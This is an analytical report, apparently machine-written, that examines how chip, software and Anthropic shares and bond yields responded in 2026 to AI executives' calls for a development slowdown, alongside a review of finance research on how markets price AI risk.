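Investors expected the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to raise interest rates on Wednesday. Higher rates tend to hurt fast-growing companies most, because they reduce the value today of profits expected years from now. They also make borrowing for data centres more expensive. On Monday the yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly reached 5% for the first time since 2023. Brent crude oil rose above $108 a barrel after Saudi Arabia shut an important pipeline, which added to fears of inflation.

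These pressures explain the chip sector's fall less well than they seem to. Traders had already put the chance of a rate rise at about 90% on Friday afternoon, according to *MÄRKTE EUROPA/Schwächer*, and the S&P 500 still gained 0.9% that day. So Monday brought little new information about the Fed's decision.

During Monday's trading in New York, oil lost much of its early gain, the ten-year yield ended slightly lower than on Friday, and the Nasdaq's loss narrowed from 1.3% to 0.6%. But the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, down about 6% in early trading, was still down 5.9% at the close. If oil and interest rates had been the main reason investors sold chip shares, the index should have recovered with the rest of the market.

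The rise in software shares is even harder to explain with interest rates, which should have hurt software companies too. It fits the idea that investors expected slower progress in AI. But it may also have come from investment funds that had bet on chip shares and against software shares. To close both bets, a fund would have to sell chip shares and buy software shares, whatever it believed about AI. The split between chips and software is still the best evidence from that day that the calls themselves moved prices.

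#### Trump's rejection

Trump's comments on Sunday should have had the opposite effect from Amodei's essay, because a president who opposes limits makes a binding slowdown less likely, which is good for chipmakers. Investors knew of both by Monday, so that day's closing prices reflect their combined effect. The essay alone might have caused a larger fall.

### How likely did investors think a binding slowdown was?

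A share price can be read as a rough average of what the share would be worth in different futures, weighted by how likely investors think each one is. Suppose an Nvidia share would be worth $100 without a binding slowdown and $70 with one, and investors at first consider a slowdown impossible. The price is $100. If they then raise its probability to 8%, the price becomes:

(0.92 × $100) + (0.08 × $70) = $97.60

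This is a fall of 2.4%, the same as Nvidia's abnormal return. In general:

percentage fall = rise in probability × percentage loss if the slowdown happens

Dividing Nvidia's abnormal fall by the assumed loss gives the implied rise in probability. This formula is exact if investors start from a probability of zero and nearly exact if they start from a low one.

| Loss to Nvidia from a binding slowdown | Rise in probability if b is 2 (abnormal fall of 2.4%) | Rise in probability if b is 1 (abnormal fall of 2.9%) |
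|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 24 points | 29 points |
| 30% | 8 points | 10 points |
| 50% | 5 points | 6 points |

The price does not show which row is right. An investor who sees an 8% chance of losing 30% and one who sees a 24% chance of losing 10% would both pay $97.60. Working out both the probability and the size of the loss therefore requires another source for one of them. A betting market on whether Congress will pass a speed limit could help estimate the probability. Analysts could estimate the loss from the orders that Nvidia would miss. Options, contracts that can protect their owner against a fall in a share, might help with both, because protection against a crash is worth more when there is a small chance of a very large loss than when there is a larger chance of a modest one.

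The loss also depends on the kind of slowdown, so a rise of 8 points could reflect many mixtures of mild and severe measures.

The calculation also assumes that Nvidia's whole abnormal fall came from a higher chance of a binding slowdown. Michael Burry, an investor who bet against the American housing market before the 2008 crisis, gave a different reason to sell. He called the warnings "hype and puffery" that covered up slowing growth at the AI companies. An investor who agreed with him would expect fewer chip orders even if nobody ever limited AI development. But Amodei also wrote that AI was improving much faster than before. Investors who believed this might have expected more demand for chips, which would have hidden part of the effect of his call for a slowdown. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower than 8 points.

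### Did investors doubt the slowdown or the damage?

Analysts who thought the sell-off excessive gave two reasons, which correspond to the two unknowns in the formula. Some thought a slowdown unlikely. Deutsche Bank wrote that competition among companies and countries was too intense for firms to step back voluntarily. Luria noted that no developer had announced a moratorium on training. "Until they say that, they're not actually slowing down," he told Roytburg. Dan Ives, a technology analyst, expected Meta and other developers to use any delay at OpenAI and Anthropic to catch up, and pointed out that China was not slowing down. If he is right, much of the demand for chips would move to rivals.

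Others, such as Joel Brookhart of SemiAnalysis, thought a slowdown would do limited damage because existing models would still need chips. Justin Post and Nitin Bansal of Bank of America thought the warnings could hurt investors' mood but still expected strong demand for AI computing power for several years. Business Standard's *Global markets fall sharply as AI slowdown worries hit chipmakers* (2026) reports that HSBC's Max Kettner called the fears "overblown" and thought slower construction might eventually make AI companies more profitable. Any such gain would go to the companies that pay for data centres, not to suppliers such as Nvidia and ASML.

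Ipek Ozkardeskaya of the Swiss bank Swissquote was more worried. She pointed out that leases, debts and power contracts would remain even if revenue grew more slowly than expected, so a slowdown could leave some companies unable to pay. The loss would then be much larger than the missing chip orders. Brookhart's point about inference does not fully answer this concern, because data-centre companies borrowed on the expectation that demand would grow quickly, and steady demand from existing models might not bring in enough to repay their loans.

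The rebound fits the optimistic readings better. If investors had still believed on Thursday that the essay would permanently reduce Nvidia's sales, they would have had little reason to buy back the shares at nearly the old price. But chip shares may also have risen for reasons unrelated to the slowdown. The Fed raised rates by a quarter of a point on Wednesday, as expected, and investors then reduced their forecasts of further increases. Luria said that lower bond yields could support spending on data centres.

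Bond yields, however, cannot explain much of the rebound up to Thursday, because the ten-year yield was 4.986% that day, slightly higher than the 4.961% at Monday's close. Oil prices do not explain the start of the rebound either, because Brent rose from $105.68 at the end of Monday to above $107 on Tuesday. Falling oil prices and yields better explain the Nasdaq's record on 21 September, by which time Brent had dropped to about $100.

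Bargain hunting probably contributed more to the first part of the recovery. Lee Kyoung-min of the Korean brokerage Daishin Securities said investors seemed to have decided that the KOSPI had fallen too far and that the case for memory chips was intact. Charu Chanana of Saxo Bank had explained the fall in a similar way, saying that AI shares were priced for both strong demand and relentless progress, so even a possible delay could lead investors to take profits. Such selling can reverse within days without any new information about AI.

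The rebound also doesn't show which optimists were right. Investors may have decided that nobody would enforce a slowdown, as Luria and Deutsche Bank argued, or that chipmakers would do well even if someone did, as Brookhart argued. Either belief would have brought prices back up. The difference would matter if Congress ever came close to passing a law to slow AI development. Chip shares could fall sharply if investors had merely thought such a law unlikely, but might hardly move if they had thought it harmless.

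## How did markets react to other pauses, delays and safety warnings?

If investors sold chip shares on 14 September because they expected a slowdown, similar news on other days should have moved the same shares. The table compares that Monday with eight other announcements. Each row covers the first session in which American investors could react, or two sessions when the time of the announcement is uncertain.

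A reaction counts as visible if chip shares did unusually badly and other news does not easily explain why. It counts as not visible if chip shares rose or hardly moved. The result is unclear if other news could have hidden an effect or if a figure is missing, which is marked with a dash.

The figures for 21 July come from The Straits Times' *Wall St ends higher on chip stocks recovery; earnings in focus*. Those for 28 September come from trend's *US-Börsen mit klaren Verlusten zum Wochenstart*, except the chip index figure, which the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻 reported that morning in *美股芯片股多数走低 Arm跌近10% 费城半导体指数跌3%* (2026). Those for 30 November come from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026) and Newsit's *Wall Street* (2026).

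| Announcement | Session | Nvidia | Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | S&P 500 | Other news | Reaction |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| Pause letter, 29 March 2023 | 29 March | about +2% | Rose | +1.4% | Micron's results; fading fears about banks | Not visible |
| OpenAI links its agents to the Hugging Face attack, 20 July 2026 | 21 July | — | +5.2% | +0.9% | Investors bought chip shares before earnings reports | Not visible |
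| Employees' statement, 28 July | 29 July | — | — | — | Steep fall in chip shares on 27 July | Cannot be told |
| OpenAI cannot rule out critical cyber abilities in Astra, 7 August | 10 August | — | — | — | — | Cannot be told |
| OpenAI announces a two-week training pause, 18 August | 18 or 19 August | — | — | No fall above 1.1% | — | Cannot be told |
| Amodei's first essay, 12 September | 14 September | −3.4% | −5.9% | −0.5% | Oil; interest rates; OpenAI's delayed listing | Visible, size uncertain |
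| OpenAI's broader pause, reported 25–27 September | 28 September | +1.7% | −3.0% in the morning | −0.8% | Oil; inflation; profit-taking; Nvidia's buyback | Cannot be told |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, reported 28 September | 28 or 29 September | +1.7% on the 28th | −3.0% on the morning of the 28th | −0.8% on the 28th | The same, and a takeover by AMD | Cannot be told |
| Amodei's second essay and OpenAI's proposal, 30 November | 30 November | +1.4% | +2.7% | +0.7% | Second day of recovery in AI shares | Not visible |

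A market reaction is visible only after the 14 September announcement, so that reaction was probably not typical. But the reaction can be judged for only three of the other eight announcements, and chip shares rose after all three.

### The announcements before September

The 2023 pause letter gave investors little reason to sell. No leading developer agreed to its terms, and AI made up a much smaller part of Nvidia's business than it did in 2026. Micron's results, published the evening before, also lifted other chipmakers' shares.

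OpenAI's disclosure of 20 July is a weak test for a different reason. To sell chip shares on the news, an investor would have had to guess that the Hugging Face attack might lead to a pause or stricter rules, and that these would reduce chip orders. Chip shares were also recovering from a slump. The Philadelphia index had ended 17 July more than 20% below its late-June record, and 21 July was its second gain in a row. Micron gained 12.2% that day. Lindsey Bell of 248 Ventures told The Straits Times that investors were buying before earnings reports because they feared missing out. If the disclosure lowered chip shares by half a percent, the effect would be impossible to detect among such large moves.

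On 27 July, the day before the employees published their statement, the Philadelphia index was down 5% and SK Hynix's American shares were down nearly 10%, according to a headline in 每日经济新闻. If the statement had come out a day earlier, it would have looked like the obvious cause of these falls.

Broad market figures put only a rough limit on how far shares fell in August. The S&P 500 fell 1.1% on 14 October, its worst day in more than two months, according to Asianet Newsable's *S&P 500, Nasdaq See Worst Day In Over Two Months*, so it cannot have lost more than that on 18 or 19 August. The Business Times' *Nasdaq climbs as chip and AI-linked stocks bounce back* adds that the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq fell more in the week of 12 October than in any week since late June, a period that includes all four summer announcements, so none of them set off a general crash. But the S&P 500 lost only 0.5%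 on 14 September, so a similar fall in chip shares alone could easily fit within these limits.

### Why did chip shares fall on 28 September?

On Monday, 28 September, investors had two reasons to think that OpenAI was slowing down. Over the weekend the press had reported that it had paused training of its most capable models, and that day The Wall Street Journal reported that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Chip shares fell on Monday, with Intel closing down 5.5%, SK Hynix's American shares 4.2% and AMD 3.7%, according to NDTV Profit. The timing alone does not show that the OpenAI news caused these falls.

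Market reporters attributed the fall to other causes. According to trend, fading hopes for an agreement between the United States and Iran pushed Brent crude to almost $106 a barrel, revived fears of inflation and raised bond yields. Its report also describes the incident behind OpenAI's pause, but does not name it as a reason for the fall. NDTV Profit wrote that investors had sold some of their chip shares after a strong week.

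Nvidia rose 1.7% on news specific to the company. The technology publication The Information had reported that China might let companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance buy Nvidia's newest chips, and Nvidia had added $150 billion to its share buyback programme.

A mechanical event study would be badly misleading here. Assuming a beta of 2, as for 14 September, Nvidia's abnormal return was about +3.2%. Attributing all of that to OpenAI would imply that shelving a frontier model helps Nvidia, which sells the chips.

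If the Journal's report appeared after trading ended on Monday, it cannot have caused that day's fall, and Tuesday is the session to examine. Chip shares were recovering before the market opened on Tuesday, with Micron up 1.6% and AMD up 0.8%. AMD had just announced that it would buy the AI start-up World Labs for $8.2 billion. The main American indexes then fluctuated all day and closed slightly lower, according to dpa-AFX's *U.S. Stocks Finish Choppy Trading Day Modestly Lower* (2026).

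OpenAI's announcements may still have had some effect. Profit-taking can explain almost any fall after a good week, so it is a weak explanation without other evidence. Oil was also expensive on 14 September, but the split between chip and software shares that day suggested that the calls for a slowdown had affected the market. Attributing the fall of 28 September to OpenAI would require evidence of a similar split.

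### The October sell-off as a yardstick

A larger fall in chip shares began on 7 October, which reporters attributed to financial rather than safety concerns. The Philadelphia index fell for eight sessions in a row, its longest losing run since October 2008, and lost about 15.7%, according to The Business Times. This loss was about 2.7 times the loss of 14 September.

CNA put the loss over those eight sessions at about $2 trillion of market value. If that was 15.7% of the companies' total value, they were worth nearly $13 trillion at the start, and the 5.9% fall on 14 September would equal about $750 billion. Chip companies lost around $3.7 trillion between 6 October and 3 November, according to a Yahoo Finance calculation in Hindustan Times' *Chip stocks rebound as Nvidia, AMD and Intel gain*. That is roughly five times the estimate for 14 September, though the two calculations may not cover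 the same companies.

The October losses also lasted longer. After 14 September, the large American chipmakers recovered most of their losses within three sessions. In October, the index regained 1.6% after its losing run ended, but more selling followed. On 2 November alone, Intel lost 8%, and AMD and Micron lost 7% each.

The explanation for October is more convincing than most because bad financial news arrived on several different days and prices fell each time. On 7 October, The Wall Street Journal reported that Broadcom was arranging $50 billion of financing for OpenAI. Investors feared that so much borrowing would make capital scarcer for everyone, according to The Straits Times' *S&P 500, Nasdaq end lower as crude prices jump, chip stocks weigh*. On 8 October, chip shares lost 3.4% after the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $20 billion lower than the company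 had signalled.

On 14 October, new figures showed American inflation at 3.7%, slightly above forecasts, which made a further rise in interest rates more likely. The iShares Semiconductor ETF, a fund of chip shares, fell 5%. In the same week, CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, lost more than a quarter of its value because investors worried about its $50 billion of debt.

The fall on Monday 14 September still stands out as a single-day loss. The index fell by an average of 2.1% per session in the eight-day run, little more than a third of its loss that Monday. But moves of around 5% were not rare in those months. The index gained 5.2% on 21 July and fell 5% on 27 July. News about one person could move a share price far more than a call for a slowdown. Nvidia's shares rose 31% on 23 November when the company reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, according to Mint's *Anthropic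 shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut*. That gain was about nine times Nvidia's loss on 14 September.

Worries about funding and about a slowdown can overlap, because a developer that cannot borrow cheaply builds fewer data centres and trains smaller models, whether or not its leaders want to slow down. Fiona Cincotta of the financial firm StoneX said in November that a slower data-centre build-out could affect how fast Anthropic develops, and therefore its revenue and valuation. The October fall may therefore reflect a greater chance that lenders will slow AI development, but it is poor evidence about a slowdown that developers or governments might choose.

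### Anthropic's first two weeks of trading

After Anthropic listed on 19 November at $83 a share, investors could respond directly to its decisions about how fast to develop AI. But the share price moved so much in the first two weeks that the effect of any one announcement is hard to detect.

The prices in the table come from Mint, Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026), MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* and *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026).

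| Time | Price | Change |
|---|---:|---|
| 19 November, opening | $111.50 | +34% from the offer price |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | +17% from the offer price |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | about −6.5% on the day |
| 25 November, day's low | $73.85 | −11% from the offer price |
| 27 November, close | $91.88 | about +11% on the day |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | +15.9% on the day |
| 3 December, close | $121.04 | +8.3% on the day |

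The fall on 24 November had no agreed explanation. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) called the cause "not immediately clear". The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* pointed to a wider sell-off in technology shares, rising interest rates and doubts about high valuations. It also mentioned a filing from the previous evening showing that Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, had each sold shares worth more than $280 million to the banks that ran the offering.

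### The rise of 30 November

Most articles about Amodei's second essay gave a share price from early in the day. Tech Trenches reported a rise of about 7%, and The Straits Times reported one of about 8%, to $98.85. By the close, the gain had reached 15.9%. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, wrote that the shares rose "on the news".

Funds that track the Global Standard indexes of MSCI, an index provider, had to buy Anthropic shares that day because MSCI was adding the company at the close. Such funds usually buy a new share near the end of the session so that they pay about the same price as the index records. Other investors know the date in advance and can buy earlier to sell to the funds. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reported that the shares had gained about 11% on Friday and another 3% before Monday's opening as the date approached.

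Such buying could have a large effect because most of Anthropic's shares were not yet freely tradable. This report has no estimate of the MSCI purchases, but for comparison, JPMorgan expects funds that track the Nasdaq-100 to buy about $12.7 billion of Anthropic shares when the company joins that index on 21 December. On 30 November investors traded about 376 million shares, worth some $40 billion at the closing price.

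The timing fits index buying fairly well. The price rose by $14.57 that day, and just over half of that rise ($7.60) came after the early quotation of $98.85, when the essay was already public. Investors who thought the essay was good for Anthropic could have bought at once, while index funds had a reason to wait. However, index buying does not guarantee a rise. Reuters' *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026) notes that SpaceX's shares fell nearly 7% on the day the company joined the Nasdaq-100 in July.

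A wider recovery in AI shares also helped Anthropic's stock. According to The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends up, led by rebounding Alphabet, other AI stocks*, AI shares were still recovering from a recent sell-off. Alphabet rose 7.35% after the investment bank Jefferies praised its Gemini Neon model, CoreWeave gained about 9%, and the security company Palo Alto Networks gained 10%. 中财网's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026) lists several more reasons for Anthropic's rise, including buy recommendations from analysts who had just begun covering the shares and purchases by bargain hunters below $83. It adds that the essay eased some investors' concerns about how Anthropic develops its models.

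Anthropic had traded for only six sessions before the essay, too few to estimate its beta or normal volatility with any confidence. Its closing prices suggest a daily standard deviation of around 7%, so an abnormal gain of about 15% is just over two standard deviations. That would pass the usual significance test, but with so little data a careful analyst would require closer to three. Even a significant result would show only that the day was unusual, which the MSCI purchases would explain as well as the essay does.

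### What investors may have thought of the delay

Tech Trenches concludes from the rise that investors did not see the six-week delay as a cost. The rise cannot show this, because investors knew of the delay from the prospectus before they bought any shares. The new information on 30 November was mainly the January date, the 14-day waiting period, the hold on general releases and the proposed law.

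A rise also doesn't prove that investors welcomed the new information, because nobody knows how much the shares would have risen without the essay. They ended the day almost 16% higher. If index funds and the wider recovery alone would have lifted them by 18%, the essay reduced the gain by about two percentage points. If those influences would have lifted them by only 10%, the essay added about six points.

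The price does make a very bad reception unlikely. Investors who believed that Amodei was giving up the company's growth would probably have sold to the index funds, as SpaceX's shareholders may have done in July. The shares also rose another 14% over the next three sessions. The MSCI purchases should have been over by then, although some investors may have been buying before the shares joined the Nasdaq-100. But the recovery had started on 25 November, before the essay. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) counted six daily gains in a row up to 3 December, and the gain on 30 November made up only 37% of the total increase.

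Analysts' comments are more direct evidence about the delay than the price. According to MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026), Ygal Arounian of the investment firm Wedbush expected no "material impacts" on revenue, because Anthropic's record had already led investors to allow for short delays. He added that longer delays could change this.

Chip shares are the better comparison with September, and they rose. In some ways the news of 30 November should have worried chipmakers more than the first essay had. Amodei now wanted a law, OpenAI published its own proposal for limits the same day, and the Democrats, who are more likely to regulate AI, had just won both houses of Congress. Nvidia fell more than 2% during the session but closed 1.4% higher. The essay might have caused the fall, but investors were also still weighing the turmoil over Nvidia's leadership, and Huang was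 due to testify before a Senate committee that week.

Investors may have stayed calm because the September losses had reversed so quickly, or because waiting periods of a few weeks don't reduce demand for inference chips. The recovery in AI shares may also have hidden a small loss. If Anthropic unexpectedly extends the delay in January, on a day without index changes, its share price should show much more clearly what investors think a pause costs.

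## What has research found about AI share prices and news of AI risk?

A few trading days in 2026 cannot show how investors usually respond to calls for a slowdown, because unrelated news also moves prices. In a study of many such announcements, the effects of that news would partly cancel out. A brief search of preprint archives and the web found no event study of the slowdown calls, though one may exist. But economists have measured how prices responded to AI regulation, a safety dispute at OpenAI, press coverage of AI's harms and the release of new models, all using price data that end before September 2026.

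### Regulation and a safety dispute

President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 is the event most like a slowdown call that economists have studied. Many people saw it as a restriction on AI development, and President Trump revoked it in early 2025. In *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty*, Kris Shen (2025) tested whether the order hurt the companies most involved with AI. Shen measured involvement by counting AI terms in transcripts of companies' conference calls with financial analysts, then sorted the companies into five groups and added up their abnormal returns over the ten trading days after the order.

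The companies that talked most about AI did 1.84 percentage points worse than those that talked least (t = −2.49). The gap shrank when Kris Shen left out large companies. After ChatGPT's release eleven months earlier, the most involved companies had done 1.49 points better, and that gap shrank when Shen left out small companies. Shen concludes that regulation mainly threatens large companies that already depend on AI, while new capabilities mainly help companies starting to use it.

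The direction of this result probably applies to slowdown calls, but its size does not. Biden's order was already government policy, while Amodei was only asking for limits, though he wanted much stricter ones. The measure of involvement is also too broad. Managers at a chipmaker and at a software company may mention AI equally often, but on 14 September 2026 chip shares fell and many software shares rose. Averaging the two kinds of company together would have hidden much of the reaction.

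Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, studied whether investors penalise companies that manage social risks badly, for example by protecting customers' data poorly. They looked at companies that use AI, excluding technology firms, and measured risk management with ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters. In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the worst-rated fifth of companies had an average abnormal return of −2.9%, and the best-rated fifth about +1.0%.

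Their explanation is a model in which AI raises profits but also the chance, p, of a costly incident:

p = p₀ + η × z × (1 − s)²

Here z is how much AI a company uses and s is how well it manages social risks, both between 0 and 1. The chance without AI is p₀, and η measures how much risk AI can add. Improving s from 0 to 0.5 removes three quarters of the added risk, so the worst-run companies have the most to gain from better management. The company's value is then:

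value = (normal profit − p × expected loss) / (required return + disaster premium)

A greater risk of disaster lowers the value of a company's shares because it reduces average profit and makes investors demand a higher return for holding them. Ceccarelli and Wang found evidence mainly for the second effect. After ChatGPT's release, options that protect against a severe price fall became more expensive for badly rated companies, but analysts did not change their earnings forecasts for these companies relative to others.

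A small change in the return investors require can move a share price noticeably. If a share earns $5 a year forever and investors require 5% a year, it is worth $100. If a warning makes them require 5.1%, the share is worth $98.04, even if nobody expects lower profits. Amodei's September essay both proposed a slowdown and warned of disaster, so part of that Monday's fall may have been a response to the warning. If so, investors thought a binding slowdown was less likely than you would infer from the fall alone.

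Ceccarelli and Wang repeated their test for 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, a decision that press reports attributed to disagreements over AI safety. Badly rated companies again did worse than well-rated ones, mainly if they were highly exposed to AI. This is evidence that alarm about safety at a frontier developer can affect other companies' shares. The sample had no technology firms, so the result does not show what happened to chipmakers or cloud companies. The dismissal was also a management crisis, and Altman returned within days.

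### Do shares with more AI risk earn higher returns?

Event studies measure how prices change when news arrives, while other studies examine what investors earn afterwards. If a share tends to do badly when AI policy becomes uncertain, cautious investors will hold it only if its price is low enough to offer a higher average return. This extra return is called a risk premium. Researchers look for the premium in a portfolio's alpha, which is the part of its average return that known influences such as the whole market or company size do not explain.

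*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Yanhui Shen, 2026) used *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 to look for such premiums. From 387,051 articles, Shen selected the 7,787 that contained both an AI term and a word for risk or uncertainty. A topic model, which finds groups of words that often occur together, identified 18 topics in them. Shen then read 20 leading articles on each topic and dropped four topics that had little to do with AI risk.

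The next step was to compare the wording of the other 14 topics with the seven categories of harm in the MIT AI Risk Repository. This comparison gave each topic a weight in each category. For example, a topic about elections, AI regulation and online platforms has a weight of 36% in the misinformation category, so an article that is half about this topic adds 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.18 to that day's misinformation score.

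To separate news from predictable coverage, Yanhui Shen forecast each day's score from the previous day's and kept only the surprise, the part the forecast missed. Shen then used three months of prices to measure how strongly each share moved with these surprises, and simulated a portfolio that bought the 20% of shares that responded most positively, bet against the 20% that responded most negatively, and held both positions for a month.

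Only the misinformation category carried a reliable premium. The portfolio's alpha, its return after adjusting for other influences, was 0.49% to 0.57% a month, or roughly 6% to 7% a year. Its unadjusted return of 0.43% a month was not statistically significant (t = 1.52), so the result depends on the adjustment. Of 75 versions of the alpha calculation, only 10 were significant at the usual 5% level and 14 more at the looser 10% level. A different method gave stronger support, with a significant premium in all 30 versions, but these reuse much of the same data, so they are not separate confirmations.

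The category's name is misleading, because its score comes entirely from the elections and regulation topic. The score peaked with news such as the European Union's AI Act and Biden's order, so Yanhui Shen reads a high score as a sign that AI policy is becoming clearer. Shares that rise when policy becomes clearer offer little protection when it is uncertain, which would explain why investors want a premium for holding them. Companies that invest heavily tend to be more exposed, and they have good reason to want clear rules before they build.

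However, the score measures how much newspapers write about AI policy, not whether the policy is clear. Many stories about a proposed law could equally mean that the rules are uncertain. In that case, shares that rise on such stories would protect investors against uncertainty and should earn lower returns. The positive premium fits the clarity explanation better, but Yanhui Shen chose that explanation after seeing the results, so the results cannot confirm it.

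Kris Shen also found a premium and attributes it to regulatory risk. In portfolios weighted towards large companies, those that talked most about AI had a monthly alpha 0.67 to 0.99 percentage points higher than those that talked least. When all companies had equal weight, their alpha was lower. A method that corrects for missing influences made most of the premiums statistically insignificant, perhaps because 168 months of data were too few.

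Ceccarelli and Wang report a larger premium over a shorter time. A portfolio that bought badly rated shares in companies highly exposed to AI, and bet against well-rated shares in such companies, gained about 55% between January 2023 and December 2024. They consider this gain a reward for bearing the risk of an AI disaster. But such a reward looks largest in years without a disaster, and two years are too few to judge it.

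If investors dislike uncertainty about AI policy, a call for a slowdown could lower share prices even when most investors doubt that a law will follow. A detailed law might reduce that uncertainty, but it would also limit what companies can earn.

None of this measures how investors respond to news about AI safety in general. The MIT repository has a category for safety, failures and limitations, but it received no weight from any topic in Yanhui Shen's comparison, so there was no score to test. The study therefore doesn't show that investors ignore safety news.

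### What companies tell investors about AI risk

Investors can price a risk only if they know about it. American law requires listed companies to disclose material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared these disclosures with 9,001 incidents in which AI had caused harm. The disclosures came from 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or used the AI systems involved. Language models sorted both the incidents and the filings into 24 types of risk, and their labels closely matched a human's on samples.

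The researchers had filings from before and after 1,901 incidents. In half of these cases, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. Even when a warning about any AI harm counted as a match, 26% of incidents had no match. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

The filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to democratic processes. Alphabet had warned investors about the type of harm that occurred when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not about the type that occurred when changes to Google's search system cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. Harms of the second type threaten other people's income more than Alphabet's.

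Investors may know about a risk even if a company has not disclosed it, since they also read the news. Allmendinger and colleagues did not study share prices, but they cite a study by Jiang and colleagues, which found that share prices react less to an incident when the company had already disclosed the risk. The same probably applies to a pause that a company has already disclosed, as Anthropic did in its prospectus.

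Catastrophic risk fits badly into this system because most of the victims would be outside the company. Their losses are material to shareholders only if the company bears some of the cost through lawsuits, fines or lost customers.

### How shares respond when AI advances

A model release is roughly the opposite of a slowdown, and there are many more releases to study than calls for a slowdown. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, used OpenRouter records covering 380 trillion tokens between January 2024 and April 2026. OpenRouter passes customers' requests to more than 400 AI models, but it handles only about 2% of the world's AI use, and its customers are probably more expert than average.

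The three economists combined weekly growth in tokens, spending and users into a single measure of AI use. They then estimated each company's exposure, meaning how strongly its shares had moved with this measure over 13 weeks, after allowing for movements in the whole market. Over the five days around a leading developer's release of a new model, highly exposed shares gained 1.7% more than the least exposed. Adjusting for other influences reduced the difference to 0.9%, which was significant only at the 10% level. Releases by other developers had weaker effects.

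Highly exposed shares earned an average of 0.60 percentage points a week more than the least exposed, and still 0.34 points more when the researchers left out weeks with major releases. The 0.60-point gap adds up to about 31 points a year, far more than a normal risk premium. Borri and colleagues acknowledge that investors may have spent these two years learning which companies AI would help. Such gains could stop once prices reflect what investors have learned.

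A short delay should lower a share price much less than a release raises it. If a new model adds 1.7% to the value of a share and investors require a return of 10% a year, a six-week delay reduces the present value of that gain by about 1.1%, or 0.02% of the share price. The loss would be larger if a rival won customers in the meantime, or if investors expected more delays. The companies also differ, since exposure in this study was highest in retail, while the shares that fell most in September 2026 belonged mainly to chipmakers and equipment suppliers.

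Bayesian Investor's *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026) assumes that if governments enforced a pause, prices would briefly overreact, as investors became more cautious and some who had bought with borrowed money had to sell, and would then mostly follow forecasts of growth and interest rates. This is one investor's assumption, not a finding. The fall and quick recovery in September look similar, but they followed a call for a slowdown, not an enforced pause.

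The market's reaction to DeepSeek's R1 shows why chip shares are a poor guide to how fast investors expect AI to advance. The Chinese company released the open model on 20 January 2025. It performed about as well as OpenAI's leading model but had cost far less to train. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025), a preliminary study, measured abnormal returns up to 28 January. American companies that had discussed generative AI in earlier conference calls had abnormal returns about 1.2 percentage points higher than those that had not, while AI providers and their hardware suppliers averaged −4.6%. Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January alone.

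Chipmakers' shares fell when AI became cheaper, and again in September 2026 when company heads asked for slower progress. In both cases, investors could have expected fewer chip orders. Shares in companies that use AI rose when AI became cheaper, much as software shares rose that September, so a fall in chip shares alongside a rise in software shares does not by itself show that investors expect a slowdown. Attributing the 14 September moves to an expected slowdown also relies on the timing of Amodei's essay.

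The steepest fall in AI share prices after DeepSeek's release came a week later, the day after its app became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. A study of only the first trading day would have missed it. Investors might also react late to a call to slow AI development, for example when a committee takes up a bill weeks afterward. A longer delay makes it harder to connect a price change to the call.

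*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) uses event studies of announcements about what AI agents can do to illustrate how investors may revalue some companies differently from others. Gong describes this work as exploratory, and it does not provide a basis for estimating the cost of a slowdown.

### What bond yields suggest

Share prices depend on which companies profit from AI as well as on how far AI advances. US government bonds make the same payments whichever companies profit, but their yields still depend partly on what people expect of the future. In standard theory, people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer higher interest rates. Björkegren (2026) notes in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* that a real chance of extinction should have the same effect, since savings would be useless if it happened.

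Andrews and Farboodi (2025) found in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that long-term bond yields fell around the release of major models and stayed lower for weeks. In their model, such a fall means investors expected consumption to grow more slowly, or thought it less likely that AI would lead to an extreme outcome such as extinction or unlimited abundance. Andrews and Farboodi (2026) extended the study to 30 releases between November 2022 and December 2025, and found that yields fell mainly around releases that forecasters took as good news about AI progress.

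The implied changes in belief are very large. According to Björkegren, the first version implied that the releases of 2023 and 2024 lowered long-term Treasury yields by a total of 1.5 percentage points. If investors had changed only their estimate of the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, the releases together would have lowered that estimate by 3 percentage points. Over the same releases, forecasters moved their expected date for AGI closer.

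Falling yields have other possible explanations. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, from the large bond investor PIMCO, suggests that AI may raise growth in the long run but lead people to save more as a precaution in the meantime, which lowers yields. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a blog post to which the finance scholars Howard Kung and James Paron contributed, also questions whether falling yields must mean that investors have become less optimistic about growth.

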